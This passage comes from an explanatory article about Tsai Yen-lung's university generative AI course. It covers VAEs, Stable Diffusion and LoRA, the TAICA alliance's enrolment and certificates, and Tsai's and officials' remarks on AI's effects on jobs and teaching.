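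The image weeks begin with the VAE, which Tsai presents as a fairly simple model whose ideas led towards today's diffusion models. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, also uses a VAE, which compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers (three colour values per pixel) to 16,384. The diffusion steps work on this compressed version, and the VAE's decoder then produces the full picture. Another model, CLIP, turns the user's text into numbers that steer the process.

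Students also learn about LoRA, an efficient way to adapt a large model to, say, a new drawing style. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, LoRA trains two smaller tables, for example 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, and adds their product to the original, so only 16,000 numbers need training instead of a million.

In autumn Tsai used the two weeks saved on images to cover popular tools and recent trends. One trend is that the two halves of the course, text and image generation, are starting to merge. Language models predict one token after another, and image generators traditionally removed noise from a whole picture at once, but Tsai describes each method as invading the other's territory. Some newer systems generate pictures token by token, and some write text by filling in or refining many positions together, so a course that taught RNNs and transformers as "text AI" and diffusion as "image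 AI" would already be out of date.

An undated course listing from Tunghai University, with the same aims, tools and grading weights as the July 2025 plan, shows 50 students enrolled. Tunghai opened the course to third-year undergraduates and above. It is only one of many campuses, so the figure is a poor guide to total enrolment.

三立新聞網 (2026) reported in *企業月搶10萬人！教育部首發「AI學分證明」 文科生也能寫App求職* that more than 60% of students across the TAICA alliance come from outside computing and communications, and that about 80% earn their credits. Free online courses usually lose most of their students, but TAICA's students have stronger reasons to finish because they are enrolled for credit and have a teacher on their own campus.

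One of them was Wang Hsing-hao, an economics student and the first person to graduate from NCCU with a self-designed degree. Wang combined a specialism in business data science and AI with a TAICA programme, then took a job in finance automating a company's routine work, according to Chou Pei-yi's *學位也能自創！首位政大生打破科系框架* (2026).

The Ministry of Education awarded the alliance's first 30 certificates to 26 students on 25 August 2026 (Hsu Min-jung, 2026, *教育部「AI學程聯盟」26人獲首批證書 新學年擴大63校參與*). The number is small partly because each certificate requires a whole programme of courses. The alliance was to grow to 63 universities and offer 39 courses in the new academic year.

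### Remarks on AI and its effects

Tsai has produced far more teaching material than opinion, and press coverage of Tsai's views appears to be thin. Tsai's broadest statement, on an early slide in the 2020 deck, is that many people greatly underestimate AI's effects and that mass job losses caused by AI are already happening repeatedly. The slide also has the line "AI will turn out to be a bubble", followed by the comment that people who do AI by boasting all day may "of course" go bust. Tsai is probably rejecting the bubble prediction as an example of underestimating AI, while conceding that it will come true for the boasters. Another line describes current AI as "weak AI" and perhaps a little disappointing, which could be Tsai's own opinion or a view Tsai meant to answer.

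The remark about underestimation has held up best. The computer-written Shakespeare in the same deck made almost no sense, but less than five years later Tsai was teaching students to build agents. "Weak AI" means systems made for one narrow task, so the term suited a network that predicts home runs but poorly describes a single model that can translate, write programs and hold a conversation.

The claim about jobs was the weakest in 2020, when the pandemic was the obvious cause of mass unemployment. By 2026, concern about AI and work had reached the government. Lin Yi-jing (2026), Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, expected a large effect on jobs worldwide in *人工智慧對學術界之衝擊*, the slides for a talk on AI's impact on academia. Lin also called AI a huge threat to humanity and warned that nobody can stop its development and that whoever controls it will control the future. Tsai's 2020 remarks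 did not go nearly that far.

Tsai Ming-shun (蔡明順), a colleague who heads school affairs at the Taiwan AI Academy, was calmer when speaking to National Education Radio after AI image generators had begun to alarm artists in 2022. According to *AI是敵是友?*, the Taiwan FactCheck Center's account, Tsai Ming-shun described the AI under discussion as still weak, with strong AI some way off, and argued that human creativity comes from imagination and inborn talent as well as learning. Tsai Ming-shun advised people to worry less and learn to work with AI.

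Tsai Yen-lung, by then NCCU's dean of student affairs, gave an online talk for Asia University on how ChatGPT works and how teachers can use it. More than 200 staff and students attended. According to the university's summary, *亞大邀請政大學務長蔡炎龍,線上談「ChatGPT原理與教學上的應用」*, Tsai said that the wording of instructions is key and that "asking good questions" is the most important thing in the age of AI.

In 2020, asking a question was already the first of Tsai's six steps, but five more followed. A ChatGPT user can now type a question and get an answer in seconds, but still has to check it, because even a well-worded question can get a false answer. Tsai nicknamed the GPT models "champion bluffers". Under Tsai's homework rule, which is stricter than the slogan, a student who asks one good question and hands in the answer gets 3 out of 10.

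NCCU's own staff can get similar guidance from a video hosted by the university's teaching centre, in which Tsai covers the principles of generative AI and its uses in teaching. The video comes with a link to further questions and expert answers. The TAICA course also covers ethics, in the same week as applications of language models, and one of its aims is for students to propose solutions to AI's social and ethical problems. The course plans do not indicate which solutions Tsai would favour or include a position on how governments should regulate AI.
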